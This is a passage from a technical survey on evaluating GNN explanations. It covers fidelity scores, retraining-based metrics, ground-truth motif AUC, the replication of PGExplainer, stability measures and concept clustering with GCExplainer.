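Zheng and colleagues try to keep the altered graphs close to the originals. Their robust Fidelity+ deletes each edge of the explanation with probability 0.1 instead of deleting all of them. Their robust Fidelity− keeps the whole explanation and deletes each of the other edges with probability 0.1. They average each score over 50 random samples. Both deletion probabilities are adjustable: setting them to 1 gives the ordinary scores, and setting them to 0 gives every explanation a score of zero.

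To test the scores, they took the known motif in each graph, deleted some of its edges and added irrelevant ones, then counted the edits separating the result from the motif. Fidelity+ should fall as this edit distance grows, and Fidelity− should rise. The table gives the rank correlations between score and distance for GINs and for graph convolutional networks (GCNs), which scale each message according to how many neighbours the sending and receiving nodes have. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are node-classification tasks with motifs attached to trees.

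| Network and dataset | Fidelity+ (ideal −1) | Robust Fidelity+ (ideal −1) | Fidelity− (ideal 1) | Robust Fidelity− (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
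| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Ordinary Fidelity+ has the wrong sign in half the cases. The robust scores are nearly perfect in seven of the eight cases and completely wrong in the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed for classifying whole graphs, generalizes poorly on that dataset.

These correlations test plausibility, and they bear on faithfulness only if the network uses the known motif. Zheng and colleagues prove that if a small subgraph explains a two-class task and the unavoidable error is low, any sufficiently accurate classifier is also "explainable", meaning that across the dataset, the rest of the graph carries almost no information about the classifier's output beyond what the subgraph provides. But this is true of any network that gets the labels right, whichever rule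 it follows.

Deleting edges with low probability also weakens the signal. If each bond of a nitro group is deleted with probability 0.1, both bonds remain in 81% of samples and the molecule is unchanged. A house with six edges keeps all of them in 53%. If an explanation correctly covers two houses, either of which is enough for the prediction, both lose an edge in only 22% of samples. The robust Fidelity+ will therefore be low, even though removing both houses entirely would flip the prediction every time.

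A follow-up, *F-Fidelity* (2024), relies less on planted answers. Its experiments on images, time series and text start from one explainer and degrade it with increasing amounts of random noise. If the original explainer was reasonably good, noisier versions should rank lower, so the correct ranking is known in advance.

### Retraining on the altered graphs

Amara and colleagues leave the altered graphs strange and let the network get used to them. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, works as follows:

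1. An explainer ranks the edges in every training and test graph.
2. The researchers delete the top-ranked fraction *t* of the edges, for values of *t* from 0.1 upwards.
3. They fine-tune the network, meaning that they continue its training, on the reduced training graphs.
4. They measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy, so a high score means that the deleted edges were informative.

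The procedure was checked on BA-HouseGrid, where each graph contains either a grid or a house and the label records which. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell regardless of which edges were removed first, even with Inverse. With fine-tuning, accuracy did not fall with Inverse, fell sharply with Truth after the first 10% of edges were removed, and began to fall with Random after 20%.

On the other datasets the differences were smaller than one might expect. A network fine-tuned on MUTAG still reached 85% accuracy after random changes to half the edges. Deleting random edges did about as much damage as deleting the Truth edges on every dataset except Benzene. Amara and colleagues give two reasons. A random selection includes a few motif edges, and losing those may be enough to cause the damage. Edges outside the motif may also be correlated with it.

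Gradient methods and occlusion had beaten GNNExplainer on ordinary faithfulness, but on the new score they came last on every dataset except Benzene. The results for PGExplainer are unclear. Amara and colleagues list it among five methods that do no better than Random, but later in the same paper they say it performs well on the GInX score and is poor only at ordering the important edges.

The main weakness of GInX-Eval is that fine-tuning changes the network. Suppose two chemical groups always occur together, and the original network uses only one of them. A faithful explanation highlights that group. Once that group is removed from every molecule, the fine-tuned network can learn to use the other, so accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a low score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide the effect of removing others. GInX-Eval therefore measures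 whether the remaining edges are enough to learn the label, which depends more on the data than on the original network. It also takes a lot of computation, and they recommend it for checking other metrics rather than for routine use.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, test an explanation by training a new network. They find the connected pattern that an explainer highlights most often and mark every node in each copy of it. They then train the new network with a penalty on its sensitivity to unmarked nodes, and test it on graphs that differ from the training graphs in some property, such as molecular weight. They reason that a pattern that causes the label will still predict it when other properties of the graph change. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by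 which this network's accuracy exceeds that of a network trained without the penalty.

The experiments used 11,200 trained networks, covering four datasets and eight explainers. In the main table, which covers networks with attention, ground-truth explanations improved accuracy by between 0.01% and 10.58%. Most explainers also improved accuracy on MUTAG, but by less than the ground truth did. On TRIANGLE, where the motif is a triangle, many explainers scored exactly zero because the most common pattern was often a three-node path. Such a path occurs nearly everywhere, so every node counted as important, which left nothing to penalize.

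The reported gains are probably overstated. Zhang and colleagues divide each dataset into four parts by the chosen property, and for each part they report the highest of the three available scores. The highest of three noisy differences tends to be positive even if the explanations have no effect. EGS is also flawed in principle as a way to find the network's own rule. If a network relies on a coincidence in its training data, a faithful explanation should reveal the coincidence, but EGS would give that explanation a lower score.

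Neither repair has replaced the ordinary Fidelity+ and Fidelity− scores. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) and *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) both use them to evaluate new explainers. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports fidelity only for completeness. It warns that a poor score may reflect the unfamiliar graphs created by removing edges, and it evaluates explanations mainly against human annotations.

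### Whether one score can replace another

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common faithfulness scores all alter the graph in some permitted way and measure how much the output changes. Scores such as Fidelity− alter the graph outside the explanation to estimate sufficiency (whether the output stays the same), while scores such as Fidelity+ alter the explanation itself to estimate necessity (whether the output changes).

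Scores that share this template are not interchangeable. Depending on the network and graph, a different choice of permitted changes can provably move an explanation's score across the whole range of the measure. The accompanying experiment, on a synthetic dataset, found a smaller effect. One way of altering the graphs gave the network LECI a sufficiency of 81 and the network GSAT 78. Another gave LECI 82 and GSAT 84, reversing their order. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the experiment shows that rankings can change, but not that they change dramatically.

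The result on padding has more practical importance. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that neither ordinary nor robust Fidelity+ depends on the number of irrelevant edges in an explanation. Suppose that only one edge matters. Ordinary Fidelity+ always deletes it, because it deletes the whole explanation, and robust Fidelity+ deletes it with probability 0.1, however many irrelevant edges surround it. They propose a necessity score that deletes a fixed number of edges instead. If that number is one, the edge that matters is deleted half the time from an explanation of two edges, but only a tenth of the time from an explanation of ten. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fidelity+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while their necessity score fell from 54 to 34.

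They also call an explanation strictly faithful, which a perfect score would require, if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. An injective network, such as GIN, gives different outputs for different inputs, so deleting any edge within reach of its message passing changes the output at least slightly. A strictly faithful explanation must therefore include every such edge. For an injective network with *L* layers, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's classification is everything within *L* steps of the node, and the only one for a graph's classification is the whole graph. These explanations are the same whatever the network has learned, so they are useless for recovering its rules.

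The theorem holds only if any shift in the probabilities, however small, counts as a change. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues note that one can accept smaller explanations that are faithful enough. The theorem also applies to subgraphs, not rules. In the toy network from the first section, deleting any edge lowers the pooled number by 2, so no smaller subgraph is strictly faithful, but one short rule about the numbers of nodes and edges describes the network exactly.

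The theorem may not apply to self-explainable networks. In these networks, an extractor selects a subgraph, and a classifier is supposed to base its prediction only on that subgraph. But the classifier often uses information from outside the subgraph. For example, the extractor may give unimportant edges small weights instead of zero, or the classifier may pool over every node. Restricting the pooling to the selected subgraph improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 comparisons. Forcing the small weights to exactly zero was less reliable, and it reduced GSAT's accuracy on one dataset from 92% to 53%.

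### Scoring explanations known to be wrong

Earlier tests of these scores used explanations that were supposed to be right, or random corruptions of them. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) used explanations that they knew to be wrong. One of their datasets contains graphs of red and blue nodes, and the class depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, so these two nodes reveal nothing about the class. A self-explainable network can still classify perfectly while giving only one of them as its explanation. Its extractor determines the class by counting red and blue nodes, then encodes it by selecting the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. Its classifier then predicts the class from the selected node's colour.

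They proved that several popular designs can reach the best possible accuracy this way, and then trained networks to do it on purpose. Accuracy stayed above 99% on the coloured graphs, and within about two percentage points of normally trained networks on MUTAG.

The deliberately bad explanations then served as a test for the scores, which should have rejected them. On MUTAG, Fidelity+ rejected only 4–5%, robust Fidelity+ 61–65% and robust Fidelity− 70–75%. A sufficiency score that replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph rejected 99% on MUTAG but at most 3% on the coloured graphs. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose a score called EST, which allows every kind of change outside the explanation. It rejected 94–97% on MUTAG and about half on the coloured graphs, the best result there apart from a near tie for one network.

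This kind of misleading explanation can arise only when an extractor and a classifier are trained together. PGExplainer works with a network that is already fixed, and nothing trains such a network to treat a green node as a code for a class. The results are still evidence against the scores, because researchers use them for post-hoc explanations too, and a score that misses such extreme failures may well miss subtler ones.

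### Choosing the removal and the baseline

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways of removing an edge, deleting it and silencing the message it carries. Suppose a node averages the messages 3, 6 and 9, and we remove the edge carrying the 9. Deleting the edge leaves two messages, with an average of 4.5. Silencing it replaces the 9 with 0 but still divides by three, which gives 3. If the node adds its messages instead, as in a GIN, both methods give 9.

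The choice between deleting edges and silencing their messages does matter for GCNs and networks with attention. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges once by each method, then scored both rankings under both kinds of removal. In 9 of the 11 usable combinations of dataset and network, each ranking did better under the kind of removal that had produced it. PGExplainer silences messages when it trains, so a test that also silences messages might favour it for that reason alone. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that researchers state which removal they used, which output they measured (a raw score or a probability, for example), for which class, and whether an undirected edge lost its messages in one direction or both. If the research question doesn't determine which removal to use, they advise trying both.

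A removal test also needs a baseline, because deleting almost anything may change the output. In the ten-graph example, removing the explanation lowered the average probability by 0.36. If removing equally many random edges from each graph lowered it by 0.27, from 0.87 to 0.60, only the remaining 0.09 would be due to the explainer's choice of edges. For Fidelity−, the baseline is keeping equally many random edges. Explanations sometimes do worse than the baseline. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which the classifiers of popular self-explainable networks seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

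A tie with random removal is harder to interpret than a loss, because a correct explanation can also produce a tie. In a graph with 28 edges, six of which form a house, six edges chosen at random include at least one edge of the house about 80% of the time. If the network needs the house intact, random removal will do almost as much damage as removing the house. A second random sample, drawn only from edges outside the explanation, can check for this. If removing that sample does little damage and removing the explanation does a lot, the highlighted edges matter more than the others. The arrangement of the edges may also matter, since six scattered deletions can break a graph into pieces, while removing one attached house leaves the rest connected. For a connected explanation, random connected subgraphs of the same size are a fairer comparison.

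## Comparing explanations with known answers and across repeated runs

Removal tests measure how the network's output changes when edges are removed. An older kind of test checks whether the explainer finds an answer the researchers chose in advance, usually a motif they planted in the data.

### Planted motifs and AUC

To test PGExplainer against known answers, Luo and colleagues built the BA-2motifs dataset by attaching a house-shaped motif to half of a set of random graphs and a five-node cycle to the other half. Since the motif alone determines the label, they treated its edges as the correct explanation. A good explainer should score these edges higher than the rest.

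They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

MUTAG contains real molecules with no planted motif, so Luo and colleagues took the correct answer from chemistry. They cite earlier work reporting that carbon rings with an amino or nitro group are mutagenic. They observed that carbon rings occur in molecules of both classes, so they treated only the amino and nitro groups as motifs. They scored only mutagenic molecules, so the MUTAG result concerns just one of the network's two classes.

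Two datasets are called MUTAG, so scores "on MUTAG" from different papers may not be comparable. Luo and colleagues used the one with 4,337 molecules. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of explainers, calls that dataset Mutagenicity and uses MUTAG for a set of 188 molecules.

PGExplainer had the highest average AUC over ten runs on every dataset Luo and colleagues tested. Its AUC was up to 24.7% higher than the best alternative's on graph classification and up to 13.0% higher on node classification. These gains are relative, so an increase of 24.7% would raise an AUC of 0.70 to 0.87. In the paper's example molecule, PGExplainer highlighted both nitro groups, whereas GNNExplainer highlighted the carbon rings and part of one nitro group.

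An explainer can get a fairly high AUC even when its highest-scoring bonds are all wrong. Suppose a molecule has 30 bonds, two of which belong to its nitro group, and an explainer ranks six ring bonds first, then the two nitro bonds, then the rest. The benchmark counts only the nitro bonds as correct, so the top six are all wrong. But the nitro bond ranks higher in 44 of the 56 possible pairs of a nitro bond and another bond, so the AUC is 0.79. The AUC is this high because most bonds lie outside the motif and are easy to rank below it. The 2021 Siemens slides *Demystifying GNN Explanations* list evaluation metrics among the three main areas where researchers go wrong when testing GNN explanations.

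### When the network does not use the planted motif

Whether those six ring bonds are a mistake depends on what the network has learned. The chemistry behind the benchmark concerns rings combined with a nitro or amino group. If the network has learned to detect that combination, a faithful explanation has to include the ring, and including it lowers the explanation's score. Luo and colleagues count the rings against GNNExplainer because rings alone don't distinguish the classes, but a feature that is useless alone can still be essential in combination with another.

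Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object to the whole practice of comparing explanations with a planted motif. The motif explains the label, but an explainer is supposed to explain the network's prediction, and the network may reach the right label by other means. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces another explainer, compares collecting the true explanation of a prediction to asking the trained model what it was thinking about, which is impossible.

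The objection is easiest to see in a task with two classes, where detecting one motif is enough. Suppose a network trained on BA-2motifs computes a number *h*, which is 1 if the graph contains a house and 0 otherwise, then applies a sigmoid to 4*h* − 2 to get the probability of the house class. The −2 is a bias term, a constant added for every input. The network classifies every graph correctly without detecting cycles.

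| Graph | Predicted class | Probability, whole graph | Probability of the same class, motif deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a house | House | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Contains a cycle | Cycle | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In a graph with a cycle, the prediction comes entirely from the bias, so a faithful explainer gives every edge the same score and gets an AUC of 0.5. If it also gets an AUC of 1 on the graphs with houses, its average is 0.75. An explainer that highlights the cycle in every cycle graph gets an AUC of 1 on those graphs, even though the network ignores the highlighted edges. PGExplainer could do this by accident if the node embeddings in a cycle resemble those in a house.

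*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the same case when discussing Faber and colleagues' work, in which explainers cannot find a motif that the network replaces with a bias term. The network that Luo and colleagues trained on BA-2motifs seems well suited to such a rule. It pools by taking each coordinate's maximum over all nodes, so one coordinate that is high somewhere in every house and nowhere else would be enough.

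The network may also use only part of a motif. A five-node cycle contains neither the square nor the triangle of a house, so the network could use either piece to distinguish the two classes. An explainer that correctly highlights only the triangle would miss three of the house's six edges. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), from the same researchers as the Siemens slides, lists synthetic data generation as another common source of error in testing explanations.

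Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. Suppose a molecule with 30 bonds has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the network's prediction. An explainer that highlights one group and gives all other bonds the same low score has found a sufficient reason for the prediction. However, the benchmark counts the four bonds in both groups as correct. The two highlighted bonds score higher than all 26 incorrect bonds, but the two in the second group only tie with those 26, so the AUC is 0.75.

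Sometimes the network predicts the wrong label. The one Luo and colleagues trained on MUTAG had a test accuracy of 87%. If it classifies a mutagenic molecule as non-mutagenic, the nitro group can hardly be the reason, but the benchmark still counts that group as the correct explanation.

The opposite error, a high score for an explanation unrelated to the neural network, also occurs. Amara and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, compared explainers for node classification and found that personalized PageRank did best on the synthetic benchmarks. PageRank scores places in the graph by how often a walker would visit them while moving along random edges and repeatedly returning to the node in question. It doesn't use the neural network, but it can do well because the planted motif is usually right next to the node whose label needs explaining. Gradient methods did better on tasks with more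 complex graphs. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, report that for some benchmarks even a random node or edge can recover the accepted explanation.

Faber and colleagues proposed three synthetic benchmarks with known answers, designed to avoid these pitfalls and named infection, community and saturation in their published code. Agarwal and colleagues later introduced ShapeGGen, which generates graphs with planted explanations for the same purpose. They also found that leading explainers fail when the correct explanation is a large subgraph, so these explainers may miss rules about long cycles or other large structures.

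Careful design can remove shortcuts from the data, but it is hard to be sure that none remains, and the researcher still doesn't control which rule the network learns. For a firmer test, the researcher could set the network's weights by hand, as in the construction by Barceló and colleagues that turns a logical formula into a GNN. The researcher would then know the network's rule as well as the rule behind the labels. But such a network may behave quite differently from one trained by gradient descent.

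Some evidence supports the ordinary benchmarks. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that scores based on known motifs were highly correlated with scores based on necessity and sufficiency. This held on BA-Shapes (where the task is to label the nodes of house-shaped motifs attached to a random graph), Tree-Cycles and a version of MUTAG. The paper concludes that if one explainer beats another on necessity and sufficiency, we can expect it to match the true motif better too.

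This makes it less likely that the networks on those three datasets ignored the motifs altogether. But the correlation may not hold on other datasets, because it depends on what each network learned. It is also weak evidence about networks that use a shortcut, for which the two kinds of score should diverge.

### Replicating PGExplainer

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer had asked Luo and colleagues to make sure others could reproduce their work. When Holdijk, Boon and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate it, they found that the paper and the published code did not match. The paper is also inconsistent in places, giving the size of BA-2motifs as 800 graphs in the text and 1,000 in a table, and describing an explainer whose first layer outputs 64 numbers but whose second layer accepts 20.

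A more serious problem was that batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network, ran in training mode during evaluation. In training mode, it subtracts the average of the current batch of inputs and divides by their spread. During evaluation, it should use fixed values stored from training, so that the output for one graph does not depend on the other graphs in the batch.

The triangle and the three-node path from the first section show what can go wrong. After one layer, the triangle's nodes have the values 3, 3 and 3, and the path's have 2, 3 and 2. The average over both graphs is 8/3. If the network subtracts this stored average from every value and then adds up the nodes, the triangle gets 1 and the path gets −1, which separates them. In training mode, with one graph at a time, the network subtracts each graph's own average instead. Both graphs then add up to 0, and the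 network can no longer tell them apart. (The division by the spread, left out here, would not change this.)

An explainer that works with a network in this state explains a different network from the one people would normally use. The mask can also change the averages, so weakening one edge may alter values at distant nodes.

Holdijk and colleagues replicated PGExplainer's advantage over GNNExplainer but doubted whether the evaluation was sound, a doubt that Luo and colleagues did not share. Luo and colleagues could be right about the ranking even if that doubt is justified, because a ranking of two explainers can be reproducible while the benchmark measures agreement with a motif that the network may not use.

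### Whether a second run finds the same edges

Researchers can check an explainer without a known answer by running it repeatedly on the same network and graph. If it highlights different edges each time, not all of those explanations can be complete.

Kosan and colleagues measure stability by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both explanations divided by the number in at least one. If two runs each select 10 of a molecule's 30 bonds and agree on 8, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. The baseline for comparison is about 0.2, because two random selections of 10 would share about 3.3 bonds on average.

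They vary the graph, by adding or deleting a few edges; the explainer's random seed, which sets its starting values; and the architecture of the GNN. They report that every method they tested had stability problems when edges were added or deleted. Two copies of an explainer with different seeds also produce dissimilar explanations of the same network, which they attribute to the explainers optimizing a non-convex loss.

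Only the variation between seeds can clearly be attributed to the explainer. For structural rules, a small change to the graph often should change the explanation, contrary to what Kosan and colleagues assume. In a quiver of type A, for example, one extra arrow can create a forbidden cycle and change the class, so a faithful explanation would have to change too. Explanations should also differ between two architectures if they have learned different rules, as they may have. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) point out in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* that comparing explanations between networks is difficult because most evaluation frameworks are built to compare several explainers on a single network. They consider a comprehensive framework still lacking.

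Explanations can vary between seeds because the graph contains redundant evidence. When either of two houses is enough for the prediction, GNNExplainer may pick one in some runs and the other in the rest, so the redundancy is visible only when runs are compared. When runs disagree, it is therefore worth checking whether the explanations alternate between a few recognizable pieces or scatter over the graph.

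Kosan and colleagues also score explanations by retraining. They train a new GNN on the explanations alone and divide its test accuracy by the original network's. For a second score, they do the same with what is left after removing the explanations. For example, if the original accuracy is 80% and a network trained on the leftovers reaches 72%, the second score is 0.9, and the highlighted edges were evidently not the only evidence for the label. Guessing between two equally common classes would score 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Like GInX-Eval, these scores depend on what a new network can learn from the edges.

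Once trained, PGExplainer is deterministic, so all its randomness comes from training. The paper introducing LogicXGNN, a method that writes a network's rule as a logical formula, reports that PGExplainer's explanations vary with the random seed and the settings. Luo and colleagues only partly address this with their ten runs, because they report the variation in AUC but not in the highlighted edges. Two runs could have the same AUC but highlight different halves of a house.

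The settings are a harder problem than the seed. In their supplementary experiments, Luo and colleagues obtained some higher AUCs by tuning the settings on validation data. This is possible on a benchmark because the motifs are known. Someone trying to recover an unknown rule has no motifs to tune against, and may be tempted to keep adjusting the settings until the explanation looks plausible, whether or not it is correct.

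Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid known answers altogether. They evaluated eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. Their stability score compares two runs on the same input by scaling each list of edge scores to length 1 and subtracting half the distance between the two lists from 1. Their second score, pertinence, tests whether the order of the edges matters to the network:

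1. Delete edges in the explainer's order until the prediction flips, up to a maximum of 100 deletions, and record the output after each.
2. Delete edges in a random order for the same number of steps.
3. Count the fraction of steps at which the explainer's order gave the lower output, and average over many random orders.

Suppose the prediction flips after four deletions in the explainer's order, with outputs of 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, and a random order gives 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. The explainer's order gives a lower output at three of the four steps, so the pertinence is 0.75. Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the level of random scores, but they caution that a value below 0.5 does not necessarily mean an explanation is worse than random, because ties count against the explainer, as at the second step here.

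The table gives their edge results for four of the explainers. Input × Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient, saliency uses the gradient alone, and GraphMask is another method that learns masks. Each range covers the averages for four task types.

| Explainer | Edge stability | Edge pertinence |
|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.57–0.68 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.96–0.99 | 0.48–0.60 |
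| GraphMask | 0.80–0.89 | 0.31–0.48 |

GNNExplainer was very stable by this measure, but its ranking was hardly better than random. Saliency was perfectly stable because it involves no randomness, so its stability is not evidence that it is correct.

The stability score is also more lenient than it appears. Nerini and colleagues say that 0 means completely random explanations, and they recommend at least 0.95 for reports to regulators. But if edge scores can't be negative, two explanations with no edge in common still have a stability of 0.29. Two masks whose weights are independent random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 score about 0.92, even though their top ten edges agree only by chance. GNNExplainer's runs may therefore disagree considerably about which edges rank highest, despite its score of 0.96. Jaccard similarity is the more relevant measure for recovering a rule from the highest-scoring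 edges.

Nerini and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's low pertinence to its lack of access to the model's internals and its reliance on random perturbations. That can't be the whole explanation, because GNNExplainer uses the network's gradients to adjust its masks. Its penalties and random starting values are other possible causes.

Their results don't show how stable or faithful PGExplainer is, because they excluded it. They required an open-source licence and scores for both edges and node features, and PGExplainer does not score features. They also tested only two-layer networks, on predictions about nodes and edges rather than whole graphs. Their library is proprietary, so anyone adding PGExplainer to the comparison would have to rebuild most of it from the published pseudocode.

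## Finding groups in the hidden layers with PCA and clustering

Edge scores describe one graph at a time, so a person has to compare many masks to see what they have in common. With the hidden-layer embeddings, they can compare a whole dataset at once, without first guessing which cases the network's rule has. If the network gives similar embeddings to graphs it treats alike, the embeddings may fall into groups, and each group may correspond to one case of the rule.

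### Projecting the embeddings onto a plane

An embedding often has dozens of coordinates, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces them to the few directions in which the embeddings vary most:

1. Choose a layer, run the network on a sample of graphs, and collect the embedding of every node or the pooled embedding of every graph.
2. Centre the embeddings by subtracting their average.
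3. Compute the covariance matrix. Its entry for two coordinates is the average product of their centred values, so the diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate.
4. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning. The stretching factor, called the eigenvalue, is the variance of the embeddings along that direction.
5. Plot the embeddings along the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

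For example, suppose a network decides whether a graph has more red nodes or more blue ones, and its pooled embedding consists of the two counts. The average embedding of four graphs is (5, 5).

| Graph | Red, blue | Centred | First component | Second component | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | −2, −4 | −4.24 | 1.41 | Red |
| B | 3, 5 | −2, 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 | Blue |
| C | 5, 7 | 0, 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | Blue |
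| D | 9, 7 | 4, 2 | 4.24 | 1.41 | Red |

Each count has a variance of 6, and their covariance is (8 + 0 + 0 + 8) / 4 = 4, so the covariance matrix has rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). This matrix multiplies vectors along (1, 1) by 10 and vectors along (1, −1) by 2. The first component therefore explains 10/12, or 83%, of the variance, and the second explains 17%.

The first component depends only on red plus blue, which is the size of the graph. The second depends only on red minus blue, which determines the class. A plot of the first component alone would arrange the graphs by size and mix the classes.

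### From a cluster to a candidate rule

An analyst can pick out groups by eye or use an algorithm such as k-means. For k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm starts from *k* centres. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The aim is a small total squared distance between the embeddings and their centres.

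With *k* = 2 and starting centres at A and D, graph B joins A because its squared distance is 16 from A and 40 from D, and graph C joins D. The centres move to (3, 3) and (7, 7), and no graph changes cluster after that. The total squared distance is 16, whereas grouping the graphs by class would give 40, so k-means separates the small graphs from the large ones. Mean pooling would instead give the proportions of red nodes, which are 0.75, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.56 for A, B, C and D, and the best division into two clusters would then match the classes.

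A person can turn a cluster into a candidate rule by looking at the members nearest its centre, writing down what they share, and checking that description against the other members and graphs outside the cluster. If all the central graphs contain a triangle but most graphs in other clusters do too, triangles don't distinguish the cluster. He, Jenne and colleagues looked for such clusters in their quiver network.

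### GCExplainer and its completeness score

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) applies k-means to the node embeddings from the last message-passing layer and calls each cluster a concept. For each concept, the user sees the five nodes nearest the cluster's centre, each drawn with everything within *n* steps of it. The user chooses *n* and the number of clusters, *k*. To explain how a whole graph was classified, GCExplainer reports the most common concepts among the graph's nodes.

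On BA-Shapes, the network sorts nodes into four classes: the top, middle or bottom of a house, or the random base graph. Using ten clusters, Magister and colleagues found that some clusters separated nodes on the side of the house nearest the base graph from nodes on the far side, a difference the labels don't record.

Their completeness score measures how well the concepts predict a node's class. It is the accuracy of a decision tree trained to predict the class from the node's cluster alone. In effect, the tree assigns each cluster its most common class.

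| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Completeness | Completeness minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.899 | 0.967 | +0.068 |
| BA-Grid | 0.952 | 1.000 | +0.048 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.957 | 0.965 | +0.008 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.956 | 0.964 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.955 | 0.949 | −0.006 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.869 | 0.713 | −0.156 |
| BA-Community | 0.990 | 0.678 | −0.312 |

Completeness is the tree's accuracy. Because the tree is a new model, this measures how well the clusters predict the label, whether or not the network's own classifier uses that information. Magister and colleagues take a completeness close to the network's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent the network's reasoning well, but the BA-Grid result suggests otherwise. The tree made no mistakes there, whereas a tree that matched the network's reasoning would have made the same mistakes as the network.

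Completeness also depends on *k*. On BA-Shapes, it was 0.810 with 5 clusters, 0.964 with 10 and 0.956 with 15. Magister and colleagues also measure purity, the average number of edits needed to turn one of a concept's drawings into another, where 0 is ideal. With two-step neighbourhoods, purity was 1.0 for 5 clusters and about 3.4 for 10, so going from 5 to 10 clusters improved completeness but worsened purity. They recommend choosing *k* by completeness while checking the drawings for redundant concepts.

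They also varied the layer, the clustering algorithm and how they prepared the embeddings. Besides PCA, they tried t-SNE and UMAP, two nonlinear methods designed to keep close neighbours together. The table gives the completeness on BA-Shapes, with layers counted from 0.

| Method | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, original embeddings | 0.612 | 0.752 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
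| k-means after PCA | 0.701 | 0.766 | 0.869 | 0.949 |
| k-means after t-SNE | 0.613 | 0.752 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| k-means after UMAP | 0.701 | 0.788 | 0.934 | 0.796 |
| Agglomerative, original embeddings | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| DBSCAN, original embeddings | 0.431 | 0.620 | 0.920 | 0.898 |

Agglomerative clustering repeatedly merges the closest clusters, and DBSCAN looks for dense regions. Their lowest score, 0.431, is about what always guessing "base graph" would give, since 300 of the 700 nodes belong to it. Scores were generally higher for later layers, and reducing the dimensions before clustering usually lowered the best score.

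Clusters can have high completeness and still be hard to interpret. Magister and colleagues listed eight concepts they expected to find, such as a house seen from its top node. On the original embeddings, k-means recovered up to five of them, while agglomerative clustering and DBSCAN recovered none. Those two algorithms grouped nodes from the same house instead of nodes with the same role in different houses, yet agglomerative clustering reached a completeness of 0.949. The comparison is imperfect because the algorithms produced different numbers of clusters.

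PCA appears to hurt the results far more on REDDIT-BINARY, a set of discussion threads, where it lowers the k-means score at layer 2 from 0.969 to 0.286. But many of the scores after PCA look like fractions with small denominators (0.286 is 2/7, 0.571 is 4/7 and 0.889 is 8/9). They may come from only a few test cases, so the drop is weak evidence against PCA.

### PAGE: from clusters of graphs to a shared subgraph

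GCExplainer leaves it to the user to find what the members of a cluster share. Shin, Kim and Shin (2022), in *PAGE*, cluster whole graphs and automate this step:

1. Take the pooled embeddings of all graphs that the network assigns to one class and fit a Gaussian mixture, which resembles k-means but lets each cluster have its own elongated shape.
2. Select the three graphs nearest each centre, measuring distance relative to the cluster's shape.
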